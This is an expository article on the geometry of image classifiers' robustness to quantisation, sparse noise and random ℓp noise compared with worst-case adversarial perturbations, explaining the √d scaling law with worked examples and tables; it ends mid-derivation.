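# Robustness of image classifiers to quantisation and sparse noise, and what it shows about decision boundaries

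## What are quantisation and sparse noise, and how is a classifier's tolerance of them measured?

An image classifier is a program that reads the pixel values of a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "whale" or "cauliflower". In practice, the pictures are often damaged. File formats round colours to a small set of values to save space, and faulty sensors or transmission errors turn scattered pixels black or white. Classifiers often return the same label anyway. Yet the same classifiers can change their answer after an alteration far too faint to see, if someone chooses the alteration for that purpose. Researchers who study this contrast treat it as a problem in geometry. A classifier divides the space of possible images into regions, and whether an alteration changes the label depends on how far the image lies from the edge of its region and on the shape of that edge.

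### Images as points

A digital colour image is a list of numbers. Networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, commonly take images of 224 by 224 pixels with a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, or 150,528 numbers in total. If each number is a coordinate, the image is a point in a space of d = 150,528 dimensions, where d is the input dimension. Changing the image moves the point, and the difference between the new image and the old one, also a list of d numbers, is the perturbation.

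A classifier computes a score for each class and returns the label with the highest score. Inputs that share a label form a region, and the decision boundary is the set of inputs where the label changes from one class to another. In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) build this boundary from pairwise boundaries, each of which is the set of inputs where two classes have equal scores. In a linear classifier, every score is a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant, so each pairwise boundary is flat. A deep network's boundaries can curve.

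To say how large a perturbation is, one needs a norm, a rule that turns the list of changes into a single size. Three norms matter here:

- The ℓ1 norm adds up the absolute changes.
- The ℓ2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.
- The ℓ∞ norm is the largest single change.

Suppose three pixel values change by +3, −4 and +12 and the rest stay the same. The ℓ1 norm of the change is 3 + 4 + 12 = 19, the ℓ2 norm is √(9 + 16 + 144) = 13, and the ℓ∞ norm is 12. All three are ℓp norms. The ℓp norm is the p-th root of the sum of the absolute changes, each raised to the power p, and the ℓ∞ norm is its limit as p grows.

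The three norms are roughly similar for a perturbation of three numbers, but they can differ enormously for a full-sized image. Raising all 150,528 values by one grey level out of 255, which nobody would notice, gives an ℓ∞ norm of 1, an ℓ2 norm of about 388 and an ℓ1 norm of 150,528. Changing one value from 0 to 255 gives 255 in all three norms. The faint change to every pixel is therefore larger than the single change in the ℓ2 norm but far smaller in the ℓ∞ norm, so comparing the sizes of perturbations only makes sense when the norm is specified.

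### Rounding, dithering and scattered errors

Quantisation replaces each pixel value with the nearest value in a short list of permitted values, called levels. The gap between neighbouring levels is the quantisation step, Δ. Using b bits gives 2^b levels. An ordinary image file uses 8 bits per colour, which gives 256 levels, while 2 bits give four (0, 85, 170 and 255), with Δ = 85. Rounding to the nearest level changes a value by at most Δ/2.

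Rounding turns smooth shading into visible bands. Dithering breaks up the bands, either by adding a little noise before rounding or by passing each pixel's rounding error on to its neighbours. Salt-and-pepper noise, also called impulse noise, sets a random fraction of the pixels to black or white and leaves the rest unchanged. The table shows each operation applied to a row of eight grey pixels that brightens gently from left to right. The dithered row uses the simplest error-passing scheme, which passes each pixel's whole error to the next pixel.

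| Version of the row | Pixel values | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 110, 115, 120, 125, 130, 135, 140, 145 | – | – | – |
| Rounded, Δ = 85 | 85, 85, 85, 85, 170, 170, 170, 170 | 260 | 93 | 40 |
| Rounded with dithering, Δ = 85 | 85, 170, 85, 170, 85, 170, 85, 170 | 320 | 117 | 55 |
| Salt-and-pepper, two pixels hit | 110, 115, 255, 125, 130, 135, 0, 145 | 275 | 194 | 140 |

Plain rounding turns a gradual change in brightness into a hard edge in the middle of the row. Dithering removes the edge and brings the average brightness of each half closer to the original, but it makes larger errors in single pixels, some of them above Δ/2 = 42.5. The error in the salt-and-pepper row has nearly the same ℓ1 norm as the error from plain rounding, but more than twice the ℓ2 norm, because it is all in two pixels.

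Mathematical work on these distortions usually replaces them with random noise that is easier to analyse. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise*, follow a common convention in signal processing and treat the rounding error at each pixel as a random number, equally likely to fall anywhere between −Δ/2 and +Δ/2 and unrelated to the picture. In the table, however, the rounding errors follow the picture closely, making the whole left half of the row darker and the whole right half lighter. For salt-and-pepper noise, they substitute ℓ1-ball noise, which has many small values and a few large ones but almost none that are exactly zero.

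Engineers also use "quantisation" to mean storing a network's own numbers with fewer bits so that it runs on cheaper hardware. Those numbers include the weights, which are learned in training, and the activations, the intermediate results that each layer passes to the next. Findings about this kind of quantisation do not carry over to the quantisation of input images. In *Defensive Quantization*, Lin, Gan and Han (2019) rounded the activations of an image network to 5 bits and tested it on CIFAR-10, a set of small labelled photographs. Accuracy fell from 94.8% to 94.7% on clean images, and from 39.3% to 30.2% on images that an attacker had altered. Yet Lin and colleagues cite earlier work in which rounding the input pixels helped to defend networks against such attacks. They attribute the difference to amplification, in which a perturbation that is tiny at the input grows from layer to layer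 until rounding enlarges it instead of removing it.

### Two ways to measure tolerance

The first measure is the worst-case distance, r_p*, which is the size, in the ℓp norm, of the smallest perturbation that changes the label. A small perturbation chosen to change the label is called an adversarial perturbation. For p = 2, r_p* is the straight-line distance from the image to the decision boundary.

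A classifier of two-pixel images shows how r_p* depends on the norm. Suppose its score is 3 times the first pixel plus 4 times the second, minus a constant, and its label changes when the score reaches zero. Suppose also that an image has a score of 10.

- In the ℓ1 norm the cheapest route is to spend the whole change on the pixel with the larger weight. Lowering it by 2.5 removes 10 points, so r_1* = 2.5.
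- In the ℓ2 norm the best change is 1.2 in the first pixel and 1.6 in the second, which has length 2, so r_2* = 2.
- In the ℓ∞ norm both pixels should move equally, by 10/7, so r_∞* ≈ 1.43.

Similar arithmetic gives the exact answer for any linear classifier with two classes, but no such formula exists for a deep network. Finding the smallest perturbation is then a non-convex optimisation problem (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2017, *The Robustness of Deep Networks*), and search methods only approximate its solution. One of these methods, DeepFool, replaces the network with a linear approximation around the current image, finds the smallest perturbation that would change the label under that approximation, applies it, and repeats until the network's label changes. A smaller perturbation may exist, so estimates of r_p* from such searches tend to be too high. Even so, for two ImageNet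 networks, CaffeNet and GoogLeNet, the average perturbation found had an ℓ2 norm only about a hundredth of that of a typical natural image.

The second measure concerns noise that nobody has chosen. An ℓp ball of radius r is the set of all perturbations whose ℓp norm is at most r, and a uniform draw from it gives every perturbation in the ball the same chance. A uniform draw from an ℓ∞ ball, for instance, changes each pixel value independently by a random amount between −r and r. With r = Δ/2 this is exactly the random model of rounding error. The random-noise tolerance, r_p,ε, is the smallest radius at which such noise alters the label with probability ε:

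r_p,ε(x) = the smallest r for which P(label of x + noise ≠ label of x) ≥ ε

Here x is the image, and the noise is a uniform draw from the ℓp ball of radius r.

Researchers estimate this tolerance by adding many random draws of noise to the image at a given radius, measuring the share of noisy copies that receive a new label, and searching for the smallest radius at which that share reaches ε. Franceschi and colleagues set ε at 1.5% in their tests of uniform noise. At the radius they report, about 985 of every 1,000 noisy copies still carry the original label, and noise usually changes the label only at a much larger radius. A larger ε gives a larger tolerance, so two tolerances are comparable only at the same ε. The same researchers used 15% in a separate test with Gaussian noise.

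The tolerance can also be infinite. If a single flat boundary lies near the image, symmetrical noise moves the image across it less than half the time, however strong the noise is, so no radius reaches ε = 60%.

Another approach is to fix the noise distribution and measure the probability that a random perturbation drawn from it changes the label. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (Wang, Webb and Rainforth, 2019) discusses a measure of this sort and explains why the worst case alone can mislead. For example, a network that reads medical scans from slightly noisy machines might withstand every permitted perturbation on 80% of scans, but often be fooled by random noise on the other 20%. By the worst-case standard it may look better than a network that withstands 95% of random perturbations overall, although patients would be safer with the second network. The worst-case distance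 locates the nearest point with another label. It doesn't measure how much of the surrounding space has another label, but r_p,ε does.

### An unchanged label need not be a correct one

Both r_p* and r_p,ε compare the label after the perturbation with the label before it. Neither formula contains the true label. Wang and colleagues distinguish three things that people may mean when they say a perturbation has caused an error:

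- Prediction change: the new label differs from the classifier's old label.
- Corrupted instance: the new label differs from the true label of the original image.
- Error region: the new label differs from the true label of the altered image.

Tolerance, as defined above, depends on whether a classifier's prediction changes, regardless of whether the prediction is correct. A network that labels every picture "artichoke" has infinite tolerance but is nearly always wrong. If a classifier mislabels a clean photograph but labels it correctly after a little noise is added, the change counts against its tolerance even though it improves its accuracy on noisy images.

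Under heavy rounding, the other two meanings can give different results. If a photograph of a whale is rounded so coarsely that only a grey rectangle remains, a classifier that still answers "whale" has kept its label and matched the original photograph, but its answer is wrong for the altered image. Researchers can seldom count errors of this last kind because nobody has labelled the altered images.

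In the ordinary case the meanings agree. According to *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (2018), prediction change and error region coincide when the classifier was right about the original and the altered image still looks the same to a person. Classifiers differ in how often they meet the first condition. Franceschi and colleagues tested a linear classifier that sorts handwritten digits into 0–4 and 5–9 and gets 84% of test images right. For the remaining 16%, a large tolerance means that it takes a lot of noise to change a wrong answer. Accuracy on noisy images, a common benchmark measure, is based on counting corrupted instances, so it mixes errors caused by the noise with errors the classifier would have made anyway.

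High accuracy does not guarantee a large worst-case distance either. In their 2017 review, Fawzi and colleagues describe two classes of images, one with vertical stripes and one with horizontal stripes. Every pixel is imperceptibly brighter in the vertical class and darker by the same amount in the horizontal class. A linear classifier can separate the classes perfectly using brightness alone. A faint shift in the brightness of the whole image can then flip its answer.

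### A factor of about 400

The two measures can differ greatly. In 2016 Fawzi and colleagues compared them on VGG-F, a network trained on ImageNet, using a photograph that it labelled "cauliflower". The smallest chosen perturbation their search found changed the label to "artichoke" and was too faint to see. They then moved from the photograph in a random direction in image space until the label changed, a test closely related to r_2,ε. This random noise also produced "artichoke", but it had to be about √d ≈ 400 times as long in the ℓ2 norm and was plainly visible.

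The figure of 400 is a scale, √d rounded up from 388, not a measured average. Fawzi and colleagues quote it to explain what one sample photograph shows. Their averages over 1,000 images per network come from a mixed test, which searches for the smallest perturbation within a randomly chosen subspace. The smallest subspaces they report have d/100 dimensions, which is still about 1,500 for an image of this size.

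## Why does random noise have to be so much larger than the smallest change that alters the label?

Random noise moves an image almost entirely parallel to the decision boundary, which has no effect on the label. The smallest change that alters the label moves the image straight towards the boundary. For a linear classifier, random noise therefore has to be larger by a factor that grows with the square root of the input dimension.

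### Only one direction counts

Take a linear classifier with two classes. Its score is w·x + b, where x is the image, w is the list of weights, b is a constant, and w·x means multiplying each weight by its pixel value and adding up the results. The weight vector w is perpendicular to the flat boundary where the score equals zero, so w is the boundary normal. The Euclidean distance from the image to the boundary is

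r_2* = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖

where ‖w‖ is the ℓ2 norm of w.

Adding noise v to the image changes the score by w·v. The part of v at right angles to w adds nothing to w·v, however long it is, so the label changes only if the part along w points towards the boundary and is at least r_2* long.

In the two-pixel example from the previous section, the weights were 3 and 4, the score was 10 and r_2* was 2. Raising the first pixel by 40 and lowering the second by 30 changes the score by 120 − 120 = 0. This perturbation has length 50, which is 25 times r_2*, but it leaves the image as far from the boundary as before.

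### How much of the noise points that way

Suppose the noise has length L and is equally likely to point in any direction. Choose d perpendicular axes so that one of them runs along w. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squares of the noise's d components add up to L². Since all directions are equally likely, each squared component has the same average, L²/d, so the component along w is typically about L/√d in size.

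The tolerance at a given ε depends on how often that component is unusually large. When d is large, the component closely follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean zero and standard deviation L/√d. Let z be the number of standard deviations that a normal variable exceeds with probability ε. The noise then changes the label with probability ε when z · L/√d = r_2*, which gives

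L = √d · r_2* / z

For ε = 1.5%, z is 2.17.

In high dimensions, nearly all of an ℓ2 ball's volume lies close to its surface. With 784 dimensions, more than 99.9% of draws from the ball have a length within 1% of the radius, so the formula also gives r_2,ε to a good approximation. Gaussian noise adds an independent normal random number to every pixel value, so its component along w is exactly normal. Franceschi and colleagues use this in their proof for Gaussian noise.

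The table gives L as a multiple of r_2* for three common image sizes.

| Image | d | √d | L / r_2* at ε = 1.5% | L / r_2* at ε = 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digit, 28 × 28, grey | 784 | 28 | 13 | 27 |
| CIFAR-10 photograph, 32 × 32, colour | 3,072 | 55 | 26 | 53 |
| ImageNet photograph, 224 × 224, colour | 150,528 | 388 | 179 | 374 |

A perturbation 179 times as long as r_2* crosses the boundary if its direction is within 89.68° of the shortest route, so a tilt of a third of a degree towards the boundary is enough. But only 1.5% of random directions in 150,528 dimensions tilt that much. The rest tilt towards the boundary by less or point away from it.

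### Why the gap grows with dimension

Suppose r_2* is 100 grey levels and all the weights have the same size. The smallest perturbation that changes the label then changes each value by 100/√784, or about 3.6 grey levels, in a 784-pixel digit, and by 100/√150,528, or about 0.26 of a grey level, in an ImageNet photograph with 150,528 values. The Gaussian noise needed does not shrink as pixels are added, because its component along w has the same standard deviation as the noise in a single pixel value, whatever the dimension. For ε = 1.5%, that standard deviation must be 100/2.17, or about 46 grey levels, in both images.

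Random noise has to be larger because most of its effects on the score cancel out. Suppose every weight is +1 or −1 and every value in an ImageNet photograph moves up or down by one grey level. If each value moves in the direction that lowers the score, the score falls by 150,528. If a coin toss decides each direction, the score typically changes by about 388. The ratio between the two changes is again √d.

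The same thing happens when a linear model predicts a number instead of a label. In an example with normally distributed inputs, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) shows that the extra error from random perturbations, unlike that from worst-case perturbations, vanishes as the dimension grows.

### The 2015 theorem

In 2014, before the theory was developed, Szegedy and colleagues reported that neural networks were much more robust to random noise than to the smallest change that alters the label. Tabacof and Valle (2015), in *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images*, added Gaussian noise to images and counted how many kept their labels. Ordinary images withstood a great deal of noise. Adversarial images did too, and the noise had to be considerably stronger than the original perturbation before all of them left the wrong class. The projection argument may explain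 this. An adversarial image lies only a short way beyond the boundary, but random noise is just as inefficient at moving it back across.

Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, proved the √d law for linear classifiers with two classes. They drew noise from the surface of a sphere around the image. The flat boundary cuts a cap off the sphere, and the probability that the label changes is the cap's share of the surface. Known bounds on the area of such caps then give, for any ε below 1/12,

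√d · r_2* / √(2 ln(2/ε)) ≤ noise tolerance ≤ √d · r_2* / √(1 − 12ε)

At ε = 1%, the tolerance must therefore lie between 0.31 and 1.07 times √d · r_2*. The normal approximation gives a factor of 0.43.

They also measured both quantities on real images at ε = 1%, using 500 noise draws per image at each radius. The classifiers were linear support vector machines, which place a flat boundary between two classes with as wide a margin as possible.

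| Task | Average r_2* | Average noise tolerance | Ratio | √d / z at ε = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 4 or 5 | 0.08 | 0.97 | 12 | 12.0 |
| CIFAR-10, airplane or automobile | 0.04 | 0.94 | 24 | 23.8 |

The match in the second row is partly luck. The published distance has only one significant figure, so the true ratio could be anywhere from about 21 to 27. Even so, the ratio roughly doubles between the tasks, as √d does.

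All the images in this test had length 1, so the noise was almost as long as the images. In the digit task, random noise of length 0.97 changed the classifier's answer only 1% of the time, even though the average distance from a training image to the nearest one of the other class was just 0.72. A move of that length in the right direction turns a 4 into a real 5.

To isolate the effect of dimension, Fawzi and colleagues used a version of the striped images from the previous section that a linear classifier can separate by brightness alone. They reduced the brightness difference between the classes as the images grew, so that r_2* stayed at 0.1. For images of 50 by 50 pixels, the noise tolerance was at least 15 times r_2*, and it kept rising with image size.

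The √d factor is the same for accurate and inaccurate linear classifiers, and because it multiplies r_2*, noise tolerance can be high even when r_2* is small. The 2015 paper shows that r_2* must often be small. When two classes are equally common and a linear classifier makes no errors, its average r_2* is at most half the distance between the two classes' average images. That half-distance was 0.14 for the digits and 0.06 for the airplanes and automobiles.

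### Semi-random noise

In 2016 Fawzi and colleagues studied semi-random noise, which lies between purely random noise and the worst-case perturbation. They pick m random directions in image space and search all combinations of them, which form a random m-dimensional subspace, for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. When m = 1, the search can only move the image back and forth along one random line, and when m = d, it covers the whole space and finds the worst case.

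For a linear classifier, the best direction within the subspace is the projection of w onto it, or the "shadow" of w. The squared length of w divides evenly, on average, among d perpendicular axes, and the subspace contains m of them. The shadow's length is therefore about √(m/d) times that of w. Moving a distance t along the shadow brings the image closer to the boundary by only √(m/d) · t, so the distance needed is

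√(d/m) · r_2*

If m is 1% of d, the factor is √100 = 10. For an ImageNet photograph with r_2* = 100 grey levels, the law gives these figures:

| Dimensions searched (m) | √(d/m) | Typical change per pixel value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 388 | 100 grey levels |
| 10 | 123 | 32 |
| 100 | 39 | 10 |
| 1,505 (1% of d) | 10 | 2.6 |
| 15,053 (10% of d) | 3.2 | 0.8 |
| 150,528 (all) | 1 | 0.26 |

An attacker who can use only a random 1% of the dimensions needs a change of just two or three grey levels per value, which is hard to see. Resistance to random noise therefore gives little protection against even a limited search for a harmful direction. Fawzi and colleagues illustrated this with a subspace that was not strictly random, built from shifted and resized copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016". The subspace had about one dimension for every 228 in the image, and they found a mixture of the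 words in it that was too faint to see but changed the label to "pineapple".

The first row of the table needs care because a single random line may run almost parallel to the boundary and meet it only very far away. On a linear classifier, half of all random lines meet the boundary only beyond 1.48√d times r_2*, or about 575 times r_2* for an ImageNet photograph. The figure of 179 for the same image is smaller because it is the length at which only 1.5% of noise draws change the label. √d is 388, between the two.

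### What the derivation assumes

This argument assumes that the boundary is flat, at least over the distances that the noise covers. Curvature can raise or lower the tolerance, and we need experiments to tell whether deep networks have flat enough boundaries. All sizes here are ℓ2 lengths. In other norms, the ratio can depend on how w is spread over the pixels.

The noise must also have no special tendency to point along w. Franceschi and colleagues give the general rule for Gaussian noise whose strength differs between directions. In place of √d, the factor becomes the typical length of the noise divided by the typical size of its component along w:

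‖w‖ / ‖√Σ w‖

Here Σ is the noise's covariance matrix, which records how strongly each pixel value varies and how the values vary together, scaled so that the variances add up to 1. Equal and independent noise in every value gives a factor of √d. A flickering lamp, by contrast, brightens or darkens the whole image by a random amount. For the classifier that relies on overall brightness, all of this noise lies along w, so the factor is 1 and the noise is as damaging as a chosen perturbation of the same length. The flicker would not affect a classifier whose weights add up to zero.

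The law can hold even when the noise is very uneven. If all the weights have the same size, independent noise confined to a small patch of the image still gives a factor of √d. Franceschi and colleagues tested uneven noise on VGG-19, a deep network trained on ImageNet, by adding noise only to the nearly white pixels of 30,000 photographs. At ε = 15%, their theory predicts a factor between √d/2 and 2√d. The measurements roughly agreed, but some images with many white pixels exceeded the upper limit. They suggest this happened because white pixels often belong to the background, so noise in them does not have a random direction relative to the boundary.

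Perturbations can also be partly aligned with the best direction. Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, studied classifiers that first clean each image with a diffusion model, a generative network that adds random noise to an image and then removes it. Each cleaning uses new random numbers, so a perturbation designed against one run is not quite the best one against the next. Liu and Wei model the successful perturbations as a cap on a high-dimensional sphere, the same shape as in the 2015 proof. They report that the angle between the attack used and the best attack determines how much protection the randomness provides. This is evidence that the cap model has some value beyond linear classifiers, though they studied slightly misaligned attacks rather than random noise.

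### More than two classes

The formula √d · r_2*/z also assumes that only one other class is close enough to matter. ImageNet classifiers usually have 1,000 classes, so noise can produce any of 999 wrong labels. In a linear classifier, a flat boundary separates the current class from each of the others. The normal of each boundary is the difference between the two classes' weight vectors, and r_2* is the distance to the nearest boundary.

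The multi-class theorem of Franceschi and colleagues gives an upper and a lower limit on the tolerance. Extra classes can only give noise more ways to change the label, so the tolerance cannot exceed its value for the nearest class alone, which is 179 r_2* for ImageNet images at ε = 1.5%. The lower limit comes from the union bound, the rule that the probability of at least one of several events is at most the sum of their separate probabilities. If the noise crosses each of the L − 1 rival boundaries with probability at most ε/(L − 1), where L is now the number of classes, it changes the label with probability at most ε.

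With 999 rival classes, ε/(L − 1) is about 0.0015%, which raises z from 2.17 to 4.17 and lowers the factor from 179 to 93. So even if all 999 boundaries were as close as the nearest one, the tolerance would fall only by about half, because the tails of the normal distribution shrink quickly. Two equally close boundaries on opposite sides of the image would lower the factor from 179 to 160. In their experiments, Franceschi and colleagues found that the lower bound held without any correction for the number of classes.

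The 2016 theorem on semi-random noise handles several classes in a similar way, but its probabilities refer to the choice of subspace. For each competing class, there is a small chance that the chosen subspace does not follow the √(d/m) law, and the proof adds up these chances. When m is large, the total stays small even with many classes. For 1,000 classes and a random 1% of the dimensions of an ImageNet photograph, the theorem's constants give a factor between 9.2 and 11.0 with probability at least 95%.

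## How do ℓ1 and ℓ∞ noise differ in their effect?

Noise from ℓ1 and ℓ∞ balls has nearly the same effect on a linear classifier that uses many pixels, provided that both kinds change the pixel values by the same typical amount. The ratio of random-noise tolerance to worst-case distance can still be several times larger for ℓ1 than for ℓ∞, mainly because the worst-case distance itself depends on the norm.

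### The ratio in any norm

Franceschi and colleagues extended the √d law to uniform noise from any ℓp ball with p between 1 and ∞. For a linear classifier with two classes, their Theorem 1 puts the ratio between two limits:

ζ₁(ε) · d^(1/p) · ‖w‖_p' / ‖w‖_2 ≤ r_p,ε / r_p* ≤ ζ₂(ε) · d^(1/p) · ‖w‖_p' / ‖w‖_2

The factors ζ₁ and ζ₂ depend on ε but not on the image, the weights or the dimension, and the result holds whenever ε is small enough. The dual p' of p satisfies 1/p + 1/p' = 1, so it is ∞ when p = 1, 2 when p = 2, and 1 when p = ∞.

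The dual norm comes from the worst case. A perturbation with an ℓp norm of r can change the score by at most r · ‖w‖_p'. The smallest perturbation that brings the score to zero therefore has size

r_p* = |f(x)| / ‖w‖_p'

where f(x) = w·x + b is the score. In the two-pixel example, the formula divides the score of 10 by 4 for ℓ1, 5 for ℓ2 and 7 for ℓ∞, which gives the same distances as before.

As in that example, the smallest ℓ1 perturbation changes a single pixel value, while the smallest ℓ∞ perturbation spreads evenly across all of them. Franceschi and colleagues saw the same tendency in VGG-19 when they searched for the smallest perturbations that changed the label of a red panda photograph. The perturbations covered fewer pixels as p approached 1, and the new label was "teddy bear", "polecat" or "brown bear", depending on the norm.

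The ratio in the theorem depends on w. To find its typical size, Proposition 1 in the same paper takes w to be a random direction that favours no particular pixel. As d grows, the factor d^(1/p) · ‖w‖_p' / ‖w‖_2 approaches √(2d/π) for p = ∞ and √(2d ln d) for p = 1. For every p above 1, it is a constant times √d. The logarithm appears only at p = 1 because the factor then depends on the largest weight, and the largest of d random weights grows slowly with d.

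| Image | d | p = ∞: √(2d/π) | p = 2: √d | p = 1: √(2d ln d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digit | 784 | 22 | 28 | 102 |
| CIFAR-10 photograph | 3,072 | 44 | 55 | 222 |
| ImageNet photograph | 150,528 | 310 | 388 | 1,890 |

None of these figures includes the constant that depends on ε. The values in the last column are slightly too high because the formula is a limit for very large d. In 150,528 dimensions, the largest weight in a typical random w is about 4.6 times the root-mean-square weight, while the formula implies 4.9, so the ImageNet figure is closer to 1,780.

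### The worst-case distance cancels out

The bottom row might suggest that a classifier withstands ℓ1 noise six times as well as ℓ∞ noise. But each ratio divides by a different worst-case distance. Multiplying the ratio by r_p* gives the tolerance itself:

r_p,ε ≈ ζ · d^(1/p) · (‖w‖_p' / ‖w‖_2) · (|f(x)| / ‖w‖_p') = ζ · d^(1/p) · |f(x)| / ‖w‖_2 = ζ · d^(1/p) · r_2*

where ζ lies between ζ₁ and ζ₂. The dual norm cancels, leaving the Euclidean distance to the boundary. Apart from the constant, the tolerance is r_2* for ℓ∞ noise, √d · r_2* for ℓ2 noise and d · r_2* for ℓ1 noise. Two linear classifiers with the same r_2* therefore tolerate about the same amount of ℓ1 noise, even if r_1* is hundreds of times larger for one than for the other.

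The remaining factor, d^(1/p), converts a per-pixel change into an ℓp norm, since changing all d values by the same amount a gives a perturbation with an ℓp norm of d^(1/p) · a. A radius of d^(1/p) · r_2* therefore corresponds to a change of roughly r_2* in each pixel value, whatever the norm.

Radii in different norms are not comparable without this conversion. *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification* (2026) measures the probability that a prediction stays the same under random perturbations from a norm ball of a given radius. On an ImageNet-sized image, noise from a ball of radius 10 grey levels gives each pixel value a standard deviation of 5.8 grey levels for an ℓ∞ ball, 0.026 for an ℓ2 ball and less than 0.0001 for an ℓ1 ball. A high score at that radius would be almost no evidence of robustness to ℓ1 noise, though it would be some evidence of robustness to ℓ∞ noise.

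### Checking the result with variances

The variance of the noise provides an independent check and gives the constants. In ball noise, the pixel values are uncorrelated and have equal variance, so the component of the noise along w has the same variance as a single pixel value. Finding that variance for each ball is therefore enough.

For an ℓ∞ ball of radius α, each value is uniform between −α and α and has variance α²/3. In an ℓ1 ball the values are not quite independent, because their absolute sizes share a fixed budget. Barthe, Guédon and colleagues (2005), in *A probabilistic approach to the geometry of the ℓ_p^n-ball*, give a recipe for such noise. For an ℓ1 ball of radius 1, it has three steps:

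1. Draw d independent numbers from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and tails that fall off exponentially on both sides.
2. Draw one extra positive number from an exponential distribution.
3. Divide each of the d numbers by the sum of their absolute values plus the extra number.

In high dimensions the divisor hardly varies. For d = 150,528 its standard deviation is about 0.3% of its average, so ℓ1-ball noise is almost the same as independent Laplace noise with an average absolute value of α/d. *Generalized Dirichlet distributions on the ball and moments* (Barthe, Gamboa and colleagues, 2010) describes the noise exactly, treating the absolute values as random shares of a fixed total. This gives a variance of 2α²/((d+1)(d+2)) per value, which is very close to 2α²/d².

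If w has substantial weight on many pixels, the component of the noise along w is nearly normal by the central limit theorem, whatever the distribution of the individual values. The label then changes with probability ε when the standard deviation per pixel value is r_2*/z, as with Gaussian noise, where z is 2.17 for ε = 1.5%. The last column applies this to an ImageNet photograph with r_2* = 100 grey levels.

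| Noise | Standard deviation per value at radius α | Tolerance | Tolerance at ε = 1.5% | Example, in grey levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 ball | √2 · α/d | d · r_2* / (√2 · z) | 0.33 · d · r_2* | 4,900,000 |
| ℓ2 ball | α/√d | √d · r_2* / z | 0.46 · √d · r_2* | 17,900 |
| ℓ∞ ball | α/√3 | √3 · r_2* / z | 0.80 · r_2* | 80 |

The radii in the last column differ by a factor of more than 60,000, but each corresponds to a standard deviation of about 46 grey levels per pixel value, the same as Gaussian noise required in the previous section.

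The constants 0.33, 0.46 and 0.80 come from the shapes of the balls, so no single constant fits every p. Franceschi and colleagues nevertheless use one in their practical estimate of the tolerance:

r_p,ε ≈ 0.72 · √d · (Γ((2p−1)/(2p−2)) / √π)^(1−1/p) · r_p*

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to non-whole numbers. The value 0.72 was found empirically at ε = 1.5%. The estimate leaves out a factor of √2 that appears in Proposition 1, so 0.72 corresponds to a constant of 0.72/√2 = 0.51 in front of d^(1/p) · r_2*. For random weights, this constant is 10% too high at p = 2 and 36% too low at p = ∞. It would be 56% too high if used at p = 1.

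The proof of Theorem 1 uses two moment inequalities instead of the central limit theorem. The lower limit comes from Markov's inequality, which bounds the probability of a large change in the score by the variance of that change. The upper limit comes from the Paley–Zygmund inequality, which sets a minimum probability that a variable is reasonably large, provided its fourth moment is not too great. The 2005 paper on ℓp balls supplies bounds on both moments that hold for every w. With exact moments for the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ balls, the same argument places the critical standard deviation in the ImageNet example between 17 and 132 grey levels. This range is wide, but it covers every possible weight vector, including one that depends on a single pixel.

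### One pixel or all of them

The ratios are most extreme when only one pixel value has a nonzero weight. Then ‖w‖_1, ‖w‖_2 and ‖w‖_∞ are equal, so the factor in Theorem 1 is 1 for ℓ∞ noise and d for ℓ1 noise. If all the weights have the same size, ‖w‖_1 is √d times ‖w‖_2 and ‖w‖_∞ is ‖w‖_2/√d, so the factor is √d for both kinds of noise.

The table gives the distances and tolerances for d = 150,528, r_2* = 100 grey levels and ε = 1.5%. The ratios include the constants that depend on ε.

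| Weights | r_∞* | r_∞,ε | Ratio for ℓ∞ | r_1* | r_1,ε | Ratio for ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel value only | 100 | 103 | 1.03 | 100 | 4.3 million | 43,000 |
| Random | 0.32 | 80 | 250 | 8,500 | 4.9 million | 580 |
| All of equal size | 0.26 | 80 | 310 | 38,800 | 4.9 million | 126 |

The worst-case distances vary by a factor of almost 400 down each column, while the tolerances vary by less than a third. The ratio for ℓ1 noise is lowest for the classifier with equal weights, but that classifier withstands as much ℓ1 noise as the one with random weights. Its ratio is low only because r_1* is large. No single pixel value matters much, so an attacker has to make a larger total change to the image.

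Some of these worst-case distances are also impossible in a real image. With random weights, the smallest ℓ1 perturbation would change one pixel value by 8,500 grey levels, but no value can change by more than 255. An attacker would have to spread the change over at least 34 values, and the total would be larger because all but one of them have smaller weights. The formula for r_1* and the theorems ignore this limit.

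The one-pixel row differs slightly from the others because of the shape of the noise. When only one pixel value changes, there is no averaging across values, so the tolerance depends directly on the tail of that value's distribution. ℓ∞ noise has no tail, since no value moves by more than α, and the label cannot change until α exceeds r_2*. ℓ1 noise has an exponential tail, which makes very large changes more common than in Gaussian noise.

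The tail makes little difference at ε = 1.5% but matters more for rarer errors. At ε = one in a million, a classifier that depends on one pixel value tolerates only about half as much ℓ1 noise as one with the same r_2* and evenly spread weights. The tail's effect is also a reason to treat p = 1 separately in the theory. For any p above 1, Franceschi and colleagues improve the lower limit so that it shrinks only like 1/√ln(1/ε) as ε falls. This improved limit becomes useless at p = 1, so they use one that shrinks like √ε.

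### How sparse is ℓ1-ball noise?

Franceschi and colleagues call the ℓ1-ball noise they substitute for salt-and-pepper noise "sparse", which usually means that most entries are zero. One way to test how well the label fits is to calculate how much of the noise's energy (the sum of the squared changes in pixel values) comes from the largest changes.

Gribonval, Cevher and Davies (2011), in *Compressible Distributions for High-dimensional Statistics*, asked which random vectors can be approximated well by keeping only their largest entries. For Laplace noise in high dimensions, they derived the share of energy outside the largest fraction κ of the entries:

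1 − κ · (1 + ln(1/κ) + ½ · (ln(1/κ))²)

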